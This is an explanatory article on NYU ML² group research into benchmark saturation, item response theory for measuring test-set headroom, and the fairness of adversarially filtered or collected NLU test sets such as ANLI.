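# The NYU ML² group's research on test-set difficulty, item response theory and adversarial data

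## Why language-understanding benchmarks stopped separating models by 2021

Natural language understanding is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to get computers to work out what a text means. Researchers compare their models on benchmarks, each of which combines a dataset for a task, such as answering questions about a paragraph, with a rule for scoring the results. Between 2018 and 2021, models improved so quickly that most popular benchmarks became saturated. The leading models scored close to the ceiling, and the small differences left between them no longer meant much.

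NYU's ML² group (Machine Learning for Language), a team under several professors, built two of the benchmarks that saturated, GLUE in 2018 and its harder successor SuperGLUE in 2019. Samuel Bowman, who joined the university in 2016 after a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford, led that work with colleagues at other universities and companies. In 2021 and 2022, the group and its collaborators began studying the tests themselves. Clara Vania, Jason Phang and Saku Sugawara are the first authors of the three central papers, all of which Bowman coauthored.

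### How researchers tested a model

A language model of that period went through two rounds of training. In the first, called pretraining, its developers gave a neural network a large body of ordinary text with some words hidden and trained it to fill them in. BERT, the 2018 Google model that set the pattern, was trained with 15% of the words or word pieces hidden at random. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft model pretrained on 78 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, books and the web.

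Researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained network: they took a copy and trained it further on labelled examples of one task, anywhere from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. For its baselines, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task. Most tasks used a small classifier on top of BERT to convert its internal representation of the text into one of the permitted answers.

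Every dataset has a test set, a portion that nobody may train on, and each example in it is an item. The answers to many of the test items in GLUE and SuperGLUE were private, so researchers uploaded their model's predictions to a website and got a score back. SuperGLUE limited submissions to two a day and six a month to prevent researchers from fitting a model to the test set by trial and error.

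This research often uses two kinds of task. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. In multiple-choice reading comprehension, the model reads a passage and a question and picks from a list of candidate answers. In one SuperGLUE passage, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One at first cannot come because she is sick, but all five turn up on the day. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and no single sentence in the passage contains the answer.

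Most of the items came from crowdworkers, people whom researchers recruit and pay through online platforms. Bowman described the process to his former supervisor, Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, using the example of SNLI, an inference dataset he built at Stanford. Each worker saw one sentence and wrote three more: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it, and one that did neither. "Contradiction" was hard to explain to non-linguists, so workers were told to consider whether two sentences could plausibly both be captions of the same photo, though they never saw a photo. This process produced most of the dataset's roughly 500,000 sentence pairs in eight or ten weeks.

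Working quickly had drawbacks. By Bowman's account, almost all of the pairs were about everyday photo scenes, such as people playing with children or dogs in a park, and a model could do well by memorising which words tended to appear together in each kind of answer. An accidental pattern like this, which lets a model find answers without the skill being tested, is called an annotation artifact. Researchers can look for artifacts by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Inference is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one should do no better than chance. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained two such classifiers on crowdsourced data and tested them on 1,100 diagnostic examples that experts had written by hand. The classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to the one in three expected from guessing, so the expert examples passed the check.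 They ran it because earlier researchers had found that crowdsourced datasets often fail.

### Top scores, simple mistakes

GLUE averages a model's results over nine tasks, including inference, sentiment in film reviews, paraphrase and grammaticality. The best baseline at its launch scored 70.0. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on the same tasks in *Human vs. Muppet* to find out how much room models had left to improve. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, collected five answers for each of up to 500 test items, and took the majority vote. People scored 87.1. By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release, the best model scored 88.4.

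The team that built SuperGLUE in response issued a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and rejected those that had licensing problems, had awkward formats, or were already too easy for BERT. On the eight remaining tasks, the team's best BERT baseline scored 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8, a gap they expected to be hard to close. About twenty months later, in January 2021, a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3. Models had already passed the human score on SQuAD 2, a widely used reading comprehension benchmark built on Wikipedia.

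Beating the human score meant less than it sounds. Nangia and Bowman called their human score conservative. On Quora question pairs, where the task is to judge whether two questions have the same meaning, BERT beat their annotators by a wide margin, but it had trained on 364,000 examples and the annotators on 20. When they kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed, BERT's overall deficit relative to humans grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, later found similar problems with SuperGLUE's human scores. The score for its yes/no question task rests on 100 items, about 3% of the test set, and the workers behind another task's score were paid $3.60 an hour. These poor baselines weaken the claim that models outdid people, but correcting them would not widen the gaps between the leading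 models.

Meanwhile, other researchers showed how easily high-scoring models went wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models relied on a shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. In the training data of MultiNLI, the large inference dataset inside GLUE, they counted 2,158 examples that fit this rule and only 261 that broke it. They then generated sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails. BERT had scored well on MultiNLI's own test set, but it got 0% right on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Guessing would give 50%.

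*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) did much the same for reading comprehension. It put simple questions to a BERT model that had scored 93.2 on SQuAD, where answers get partial credit for overlapping words. Told that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, and asked who is not an actor, the model answered Mark. It failed every item of that type and every item that required working out whom "he" or "she" referred to.

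These tests use sentences generated from templates and aimed at suspected weak spots, so a 100% failure rate on one template does not show how often a model errs on ordinary text. Ribeiro and colleagues report that a smaller BERT model that failed simple negation templates still correctly classified 91.5% of real film-review sentences containing a negation. The models tested were also weaker than those leading the leaderboards by 2021, but the stronger models had gaps too. Bowman's slides from late 2019, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, show T5, a much larger Google model then close to the human score on SuperGLUE, 10 points behind people on the benchmark's separate diagnostic set. That set checks, for instance, whether a model recognizes that "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives" while "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail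 "I ate some friends". Models still had plenty to learn, but their headline scores had almost no room left to reflect further progress.

### Four criteria for a working benchmark

In April 2021, Bowman and George Dahl, a researcher at Google, proposed four criteria for benchmarks in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), a position paper with no new experiments. They argued that a benchmark should be valid, have reliable labels, have enough statistical power, and not reward socially biased models. They believed that no existing benchmark for a hard, broad language task met all four.

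A benchmark is valid if a clearly higher score on it is strong evidence of a better model. Its items must cover the full range of language in the chosen domain, exercise every skill the task calls for, and be free enough of artifacts that no model can get near human scores by a shortcut. Bowman and Dahl knew of no simple test for validity, and they found problems with each usual source of items. Questions that people type into a search engine are limited by what they think it can handle. Experts tend to write about the phenomena they study. Crowdworkers without guidance produce a lot of repetitive, easy material.

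Some benchmark items are mislabelled. Declerck and colleagues found a SuperGLUE item where the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is "true", although the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. Other items have no clear answer because the annotation guidelines are vague. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write concise instructions that matched the existing labels for the Quora question pairs. Bowman and Dahl thought that collecting several independent annotations per item would mostly deal with careless mislabelling, and that careful piloting would mostly deal with vague guidelines.

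Legitimate disagreement between annotators is harder to remove. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but Bowman and Dahl note that pedants and regulatory officials have argued that it does. A model can learn from the training set which answer annotators usually give, while a person taking the test just reports their own reading. With enough such items, a model can outscore every individual human without understanding anything better. Bowman and Dahl cite a 2019 study that found about 20% of items in several inference datasets to be significantly ambiguous. Benchmark builders can discard these items, or they can ask models to predict how annotators' answers divide, which takes many more annotations per item.

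Under the criterion on social bias, a benchmark should favour the model without harmful biases when two models are otherwise equal. Text from crowdworkers or the web contains stereotypes, and a model that learns them may score higher as a result. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model contexts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were reversed, it erred only 3.2% of the time. Bowman and Dahl admit that no list of harmful biases will satisfy every culture. They propose additional test sets, each for one type of bias, with results reported next to the main score. SuperGLUE already required researchers to run a gender-bias test, but most papers left out the result.

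Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference between two models, and here the effect of saturation can be calculated. Suppose two models answer the same $n$ items and disagree, one right and the other wrong, on a share $d$ of them. Only those items help to tell the models apart. To detect a true difference in accuracy of $\delta$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly

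$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

items. For a rise from 80% to 81%, with disagreement on 3% of items, this comes to about 2,400. Bowman and Dahl likewise say a few thousand, relying on an analysis by Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Now take a rise from 98% to 98.1%. It removes the same proportion of the remaining errors, one in twenty, but $\delta$ is ten times smaller and enters the formula squared. The requirement becomes about 240,000 items, a hundred times as many.

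The factor of a hundred holds if the two models still disagree on 3% of items, but models that are each wrong only 2% of the time will probably disagree less often. If disagreement falls in proportion to the error rate, to 0.3%, about 24,000 items are enough, ten times as many as before. Every test set in SuperGLUE and all but one in GLUE have fewer items than that. The smallest has 146, so one answer changes the score by 0.7 points. Card and colleagues had already concluded that, for several GLUE tasks, most attempted comparisons with the best models were underpowered.

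A benchmark builder can therefore collect far more items or find items that strong models still get wrong. For the first option, Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 inference items with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about how fast people work. The second option looks cheaper, but the builder has to know how to find hard items. In his 2019 slides, Bowman wondered whether the field was getting better at building models faster than it was getting better at building hard tests.

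The group's next three papers each addressed part of this problem. Vania and her coauthors used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to find out which existing test sets could still be used to distinguish between strong models. Bowman and Dahl had argued against using a model to pick out harder items, and Phang and his coauthors asked whether this can be done without making the test unfair to other models. Sugawara and his coauthors studied what gets crowdworkers to write hard questions.

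## 2021: Measuring which test sets still separate strong models

Accuracy alone is a poor guide for a benchmark builder who wants to collect useful hard items. If the best model scores 80% on each of two test sets, the items it misses in one may be ones that a slightly better model would get right, while those in the other may have faulty answer keys, so that no real improvement would raise the score. To distinguish such cases, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers that many models gave to each item and compared 29 English test sets on a single scale.

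### How item response theory works

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to build and score tests such as the SAT and the GRE. It uses a table of which test-taker got which item right to estimate each test-taker's ability together with each item's properties, such as difficulty. An item is judged hard if only able test-takers get it right, and getting hard items right is evidence of ability.

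Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, brought the method into language research. They had nearly 1,000 crowdworkers label each of 180 sentence pairs from SNLI, and used the answers to build a scale on which they could compare an inference system with people. Vania and her coauthors used models as the test-takers instead. They described each item with a three-parameter curve:

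$$p = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a model gets the item right, and $\theta$ is the model's ability. The other three symbols describe the item. Its difficulty, $\beta$, is the ability level at which the curve is steepest. Around that level, models go from usually failing the item to usually passing it, and the item's discrimination, $\alpha$, sets how sharply that change happens. The guessing parameter, $\gamma$, is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, which should be about 0.25 for a question with four options.

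To find out how much an item can still reveal about progress, Vania and her coauthors took the slope of its curve at the ability of the best model they tested. They called this the item's locally estimated headroom (LEH). If $s$ stands for the fraction $1/(1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)})$, the slope is $(1-\gamma)\,\alpha\,s(1-s)$. Take three items with $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, and a best model at $\theta = 1.5$:

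| Difficulty β | Chance of success at θ = 1.5 | Chance for a better model at θ = 2 | LEH |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.93% | 99.97% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 79.83% | 91.06% | 0.295 |
| 4 | 25.50% | 26.35% | 0.010 |

Both models almost always pass the easy item and are close to guessing on the very hard one, so only the middle item clearly shows which model is better. A very hard item is therefore nearly as useless for comparing models as a very easy one, at least until much stronger models arrive.

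High discrimination does not guarantee headroom either. If the hardest item had an $\alpha$ of 0.5 instead of 2, its curve would be flatter overall but start to rise earlier, and its slope at the best model's ability would be 0.065, more than six times as large. An item with high discrimination separates models well if their ability is near its difficulty, but it barely separates the rest.

### The comparison of 29 test sets

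The team chose test sets that looked unsolved, meaning the best published model scored no more than three points above people. The items also had to be short enough for the models of the day and easy to score automatically, one at a time. Where the official test answers were private, the team used half of the public validation data as a test set. That left some very small samples, such as 28 items for CommitmentBank, an inference dataset from SuperGLUE.

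The team evaluated 18 pretrained models. Six were BERT or well-known related models, including RoBERTa-Large and ALBERT-XXL, which performed best. The other twelve were MiniBERTas, versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million to 1 billion words. The team included weak models because an item response model fits poorly when all the models tested are strong. For the same reason, they recorded each model's answers at five points during fine-tuning: after 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the maximum number of steps, and at the point with the best validation score. This gave 90 responses per item.

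They then fitted a single IRT model to all the data. An exact calculation was infeasible with three unknowns for each of tens of thousands of items, so they used variational inference, which approximates the true probability distribution of the unknowns by fitting a simpler one to it as closely as possible. They weighted items by the inverse of their dataset's size so that SNLI's 10,000 items did not outweigh the smaller sets. They compared datasets by the 75th percentile of LEH, the value that a quarter of a dataset's items exceed.

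Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most headroom. SNLI, MultiNLI and CommitmentBank were among those with the least, and the team judged them largely saturated.

| Test set | What the model has to do | RoBERTa-Large | People | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | Find an answer in a passage by tracking who or what is being referred to | 78.7% | 93.0% | High |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a story | 84.1% | 95.6% | High |
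| MC-TACO | Judge answers about when, how long or how often things happen | 55.9% | 75.8% | High |
| SNLI | Natural language inference on photo captions | 92.7% | – | Low |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference on many genres | 89.7% | 92.0% | Low |
| CommitmentBank | Decide whether a text entails a clause embedded in it | 90.5% | 95.8% | Low |

BERT-Large scored 43.9% on HellaSwag, 40 points behind RoBERTa-Large, but the two were only about 5 points apart on MultiNLI. Part of the HellaSwag gap is by design, since the dataset's builders had used BERT to filter out items that were too easy.

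The hardest items came from SQuAD 2, NewsQA, QuAIL, ARC-Challenge and MC-TACO, but only MC-TACO was also among the three test sets with the most headroom. Most of the models did poorly on ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, and RoBERTa-Large got 37.5% right. However, its items separated stronger models from weaker ones only moderately well.

Span selection, in which a model answers by marking a span of text in the passage, was the format that discriminated best between models. Vania and colleagues suspected that this had less to do with language understanding than with the number of possible answers. A passage contains many spans, so a weak model rarely guesses the right one. They also pointed out that the format excludes questions whose answers aren't stated in the passage, and these may need more reasoning.

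For the 22 datasets with human scores, LEH had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human–model gap, the difference between human accuracy and RoBERTa-Large's. With so few datasets, a correlation below about 0.42 is hard to tell from zero. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of pronoun resolution, had the largest gap, 21 points, but was not in the top three for headroom, while HellaSwag was, with a gap of 11.5 points. The gap also has problems as a measure. On NewsQA, RoBERTa-Large scored 57.8% and people scored 46.5%, probably because the scoring requires an exact match and people often mark a slightly different stretch of text from the official answer.

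To check that the scores did not depend too much on the strongest models, the team removed RoBERTa, XLM-R and ALBERT and refitted the curves using only BERT and weaker models. The new 75th-percentile scores correlated with the old ones at 95.5%. This supports the ranking as a whole, but gives less support to the top of it, because Quoref and HellaSwag were among the five datasets whose scores moved by more than 0.02. The check also tests only whether the estimates are stable, and does not show that high-LEH datasets go on to separate new models.

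LEH does not measure validity, so a test set can have plenty of headroom and still test the wrong skill, or one that doesn't matter. Vania and colleagues advised against reading their ranking as a list of benchmarks to work on, and said that researchers would need to repeat the analysis as models and datasets changed.

### Weak points in the fit

IRT assumes that test-takers answer independently, as Lalor and colleagues state, but the 90 responders do not. Sixty of them are snapshots of MiniBERTas, and every model appears five times, at different stages of the same training run. A quirk shared by RoBERTa-style models is therefore counted many times, which makes the curves look better supported than they are. The same problem affects much larger collections of models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models and left out any pair whose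 right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. They still warn that their models amount to fewer than 114 independent test-takers.

The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where LEH is measured. No model in the data is stronger than ALBERT-XXL, so estimates of how steeply a curve rises at its level, and whether it keeps rising, depend heavily on the assumption that every item follows the same kind of S-shape.

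The analysis also assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability on all 29 datasets. The training setup makes this assumption less safe, because the team tuned their training settings on RoBERTa-Large only and reused them for the other models. XLM-R, a multilingual model, got 91.7% on SNLI but only 57.2% on RTE, a two-way inference task on which the smaller RoBERTa-Base got 80.4%. That looks more like a failed training run than a lack of ability, but the fit can't distinguish between the two.

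One dimension was a tolerable simplification for the mostly similar tasks in the 2021 study, but later evidence suggests that whether a single scale works depends on what the tests measure. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, estimated abilities separately on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, and found high correlations between most of them. A single scale fits safety tests poorly. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied up to 192 models on eight benchmarks that check whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. One factor explained 47% of the variation in ability, and three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so these differences partly cancel out when the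 two scores are averaged.

The most serious weakness is the handling of wrong answer keys. Vania and her coauthors constrain $\alpha$ to be positive, so every curve must rise with ability. On a mislabelled item, the true curve may fall, because strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while weak ones sometimes happen to give the official answer. Such an item can only be fitted as very hard or barely discriminating, and it can then count as headroom. For instance, a mislabelled item fitted with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.25$ has a slope of 0.11 at the ability of the best model in the earlier example. That is over a third of the well-placed item's slope, though a better model would gain nothing from the mislabelled item.

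The hardest MC-TACO item the team printed may be an example of this. The question is what time of day the Beatles gave a press conference about a new film. The answer key accepts all four options, including 6:00 AM, so a model that rejects a press conference at that hour gets the item wrong.

Other researchers were already using a more flexible version of IRT in 2021. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues fitted it to 161 systems submitted to the SQuAD 2 leaderboard and allowed discrimination to be negative. They inspected 60 items by hand, ten from each of six groups, and found far more annotation errors among those with negative discrimination than among ordinary items, though the sample was small and the three annotators agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that ranking systems by IRT ability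 gave steadier results than ranking them by accuracy, especially with only a small sample of the items.

Land and Bikel extended this by adding a fourth parameter, a ceiling on how often even an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the answer key. For each item, they compared a fit with the ceiling at 100% to one with the ceiling at zero. They flagged the item for review if the zero-ceiling fit was better, which meant that stronger models agreed with the answer key less often than weaker ones. Among the 200 most suspicious of 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, 95% had wrong keys, excluding items with no clear answer.

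That figure relies on labels from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that weighed the judgments of several other strong models. The labels are not fully independent of the method, which looks for disagreement between strong models and the key. A correctly labelled item with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern, so Land and Bikel recommend human review before anyone changes a label. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% precision, so much of the benefit is available without curve fitting. This ranking would have added little work to the 2021 study, although it would have been noisier with only a handful of strong models.

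However, Fonseca Rivera and coauthors compared models of increasing complexity and found that adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks once they penalized complexity.

Regularization, the use of prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values, mattered more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the 25 items on one benchmark that discriminated best for one half of the models, then refitted the curves to the other half. The items kept 28% of their discrimination without regularization and 68% with it. Vania's team had reached a similar view by trial and error, tightening their priors after looser ones produced unusable fits. Whether to include a guessing parameter is less clear. Most safety benchmarks ask for free-form replies, where there is little to guess, whereas many of the 2021 test sets were multiple-choice. On Land and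 Bikel's multiple-choice items, fixing the guessing rate at chance hurt error detection more than any other change to the limits on the parameters.

Even a well-fitted difficulty score does not explain why an item is hard. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the 20 hardest items all had the answer "no", and 19 of the 20 easiest had the more common answer "yes". Models that choose the common answer when unsure would produce this pattern. In *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset NLP Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022) expected items from the same dataset to have similar IRT parameters, but found that items grouped by their correct label instead. They had only seven models per task, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that some of the difficulty IRT measures reflects models' preference for certain answers.

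### Checking the forecast for HellaSwag

HellaSwag looked much less useful in at least one later study, which appeared in June 2026. Truong and colleagues wanted to use small models to predict which training data would produce the best larger model. Their IRT method worked on most of the ten benchmarks but found no usable trend on HellaSwag. They attributed this to low information per item, a measure of how precisely an item estimates a model's ability. In a two-parameter model, an item's information equals its discrimination times the slope of its curve, so it is closely related to LEH. HellaSwag's items were too similar in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.55 for ARC-Challenge.

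This result isn't a fair test of the 2021 forecast, though it seems to contradict it, because the two studies prepared and scored their models differently. Truong's team used 6,612 checkpoints taken straight from pretraining, from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Vania's team first fine-tuned their models on HellaSwag's roughly 40,000 training examples. The 2026 analysis used the probability that a model gave to the correct ending, while the 2021 analysis used only whether its answer was right or wrong. Truong and colleagues regard the low information as a property of the benchmark itself, but the 40-point difference between BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large suggests that it also depends on which models are tested and how. A proper check of the forecast would be to fine-tune models somewhat stronger than ALBERT-XXL on HellaSwag and measure how far apart their scores are.

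LEH also measures saturation only from right and wrong answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether the way a model solves an easy item predicts its performance on harder ones. The researchers took items that the three best earlier models had all solved and kept only the newer models' correct solutions. A language model then compared these solutions in pairs with those of earlier models of known ability. For 16 newer models, the predictions of ability on harder items had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the earlier models' average ability.

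The approach would have helped little with SNLI in 2021, when a fine-tuned classifier returned only a label, with no reasoning. It also became inaccurate when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, developers began releasing many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judged against the models of late 2024, five of them were rated 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the ability scale in mathematics. Removing their reasoning from the transcripts only cut the squared error by about half. LEH has the same risk, because its curves describe how earlier models improved, and the next ones may improve differently.

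## 2021–2022: Test sets built from the questions a model gets wrong

A benchmark builder who needs hard items can use a model, called the adversary model, to find them. In adversarial filtering, the builder takes an existing dataset and removes the items that are easy for the adversary, as HellaSwag's builders did with BERT. In adversarial data collection, people write new items until the adversary gets one wrong. Both methods guarantee a test that at least one good model does badly on. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a test still ranks the other models correctly.

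### The case for a moving target

The best-known adversarially collected dataset is ANLI, a natural language inference dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. Each crowdworker was given a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", wrote a hypothesis to fit, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. Only failures that passed this check could enter the test set. The team then trained a stronger model on the new data and started another round. The adversary was BERT-Large in round 1 and a set of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3.

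Nie and colleagues presented this as a solution to saturation, because the test set is a "moving post" that gets harder as models improve. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a public platform on the same idea, starting with inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They argued that artifacts inflate scores on ordinary test sets. They also argued that these test sets measure average performance, although worst-case performance matters more for systems in critical use.

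The process also measures the share of attempts that fool the model. In ANLI this share fell from 18% in round 1 to 8% in round 2. It rose slightly in round 3, when the passages became more varied, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 7%. The drawback is that the items cost more to write and check, about $1.00 each for ANLI compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues hoped the items would justify the extra cost by staying useful for longer.

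### Winning by making different errors

Bowman and Dahl objected that a model can rank first on a benchmark built from an adversary model's errors by making different errors, without making fewer. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, model B answers 88 correctly, and both miss four of the same questions. If A is the adversary, the test contains only the ten questions A missed, so A scores 0% and B scores 60%. If B is the adversary, the test contains the twelve questions B missed, so B scores 0% and A scores 67%. A third model that got 20 questions wrong, none of them among A's ten, would get a perfect score on the first test despite being the worst of the three.

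Bowman and Dahl worried that developers would exploit this, for instance by pretraining a model only on text that the adversary had never seen. They also noted that the method removes questions testing skills the adversary has already mastered, so a new model that lacks those skills isn't penalized. In their 2023 paper on superhuman scores, Tedeschi and colleagues added that annotators may focus on a few quirks of the model they are trying to fool and fill the test with rare cases.

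ANLI's own results show the problem. The models in the first two rows below were trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Those in the last two rows were also trained on ANLI's training data and a fact-checking dataset.

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
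| XLNet, with ANLI training | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa, with ANLI training | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on ordinary inference data but worse in the two rounds that workers had written against RoBERTa. The gap in round 2 could be due to chance, but the gap in round 3, nearly 7 points on 1,200 items, is too large for that. XLNet, which workers never wrote against, shows a similar pattern after training on ANLI. It trailed RoBERTa in round 1 and led in rounds 2 and 3, though its leads were small enough to be due to chance.

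Nie and colleagues concluded, more favourably, that the workers had found weaknesses of the whole model class. In the later rounds, they picked the adversary at random from several separately trained copies of RoBERTa, and these copies still scored below chance. This reasonably addresses the worry about one unlucky copy, but it does not help with comparisons between classes, because a weakness common to all RoBERTa models may not affect BERT or XLNet.

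### Filtering four datasets with 18 adversaries

Collecting a new ANLI for every possible adversary would be far too expensive, but filtering needs only computing time. Phang and colleagues used AFLite, an algorithm that earlier researchers had applied to whole datasets before splitting them into training and test portions. They adapted it so that evaluation items never influence the filter:

1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert every training and evaluation item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
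2. Train 64 weak classifiers on these embeddings, each on a different random subset of the training items.
3. Have every classifier predict the labels of all the evaluation items, and of the training items it has not seen.
4. Remove every evaluation item that at least 75% of the classifiers get right. Remove the most predictable training items by the same threshold, up to a fixed number per round.
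5. Repeat with what is left, and stop when too few training items pass the threshold to fill a round's quota.

The first round alone usually removed more than half of the evaluation items.

The team filtered the validation sets of MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The adversary was each of 18 pretrained models in turn, ranging from a MiniBERTa pretrained on a million words to a DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters. The team then tested all 18 on every filtered set, after a separate round of fine-tuning on the full training data. So when a model was tested on a set filtered with the same model, the two copies shared their pretraining but not their fine-tuning. The results are averages over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

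Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

The ranking of the models changed with the adversary on all four datasets. Strong adversaries changed it drastically on MultiNLI and SNLI. On the other two, better models still tended to rank higher, though their order varied. Nearly every model also dropped several places on a test filtered with its own pretrained base, and none moved up. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

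Phang and colleagues offered a less damning explanation for the scrambled rankings. If a filter leaves only items that are too hard for every model, all the models are close to guessing, and a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Vania and her coauthors had also found that hard items do not always separate models. On the two inference datasets, the scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so noise probably explains much of the scrambling there.

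Random reshuffling does not explain why a model ranks lower on a test set built from the questions it gets wrong. Reshuffling would pull the top models down towards the middle, but it would also lift some in the lower half, and none rose. The size of the fall is harder to interpret for the best models, because any equally strong adversary would have caused some of it.

The filter also tended to keep items that people disagree about. Five annotators had labelled each item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the datasets' builders accepted an item only if at least three agreed. Average agreement was 88.5% on MultiNLI as a whole, 87.2% on the items left by the weakest adversary and 73.2% on those left by the strongest. Agreement on an accepted item can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so an average of 73.2% means that two of the five annotators rejected the official label on at least a third of these items.

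Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. But any filter that keeps the items a model gets wrong will increase the share with wrong answer keys, and a more accurate adversary will increase it further. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and the adversary always disagrees with those keys. If it gets 90% of the sound items right, the filter keeps 98 sound items and the 20 faulty ones, so 17% of the new test has wrong keys. If it gets 98% right, the share is about half.

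The paper suggests that test-set builders could filter with several different adversaries, or weight items by how many adversaries get them wrong, which should spread the unfairness more evenly. This would take more resources and would still favour contentious items, since every adversary favoured them. For those items, the paper suggests, as Bowman and Dahl do, that models should predict how annotators' answers divide.

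Phang and colleagues also tested the models on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, whose reading comprehension questions were each written by people to fool one of three models. Stronger adversaries again produced harder items. About half of the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round, and most scored at chance on the later two, apart from the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those two rounds, scored clearly below chance. The team drew weaker conclusions here because only two of their 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as adversaries in these datasets. Neither was among the strongest models, which had distorted results the most in the filtering experiments.

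### Is the method "unfixably broken"?

The paper ends by accepting that adversarial construction can work, but advises researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's own score. Bowman, a co-author, went much further in a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, calling the method "unfixably broken" for making benchmark test sets. He still thought it promising for collecting training data, analysing how models behave, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

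Part of Bowman's argument follows from how these test sets are built. The model used as the adversary scores zero by construction, however good it is, as long as it makes some errors or debatable judgments. A competent human reader would also score zero on a test built the same way from their own answers. An absolute score on such a test is therefore almost useless as a measure of ability. Bowman added that common annotation interfaces make it easy for workers to label debatable items against the model, because they can see its answer before they decide.

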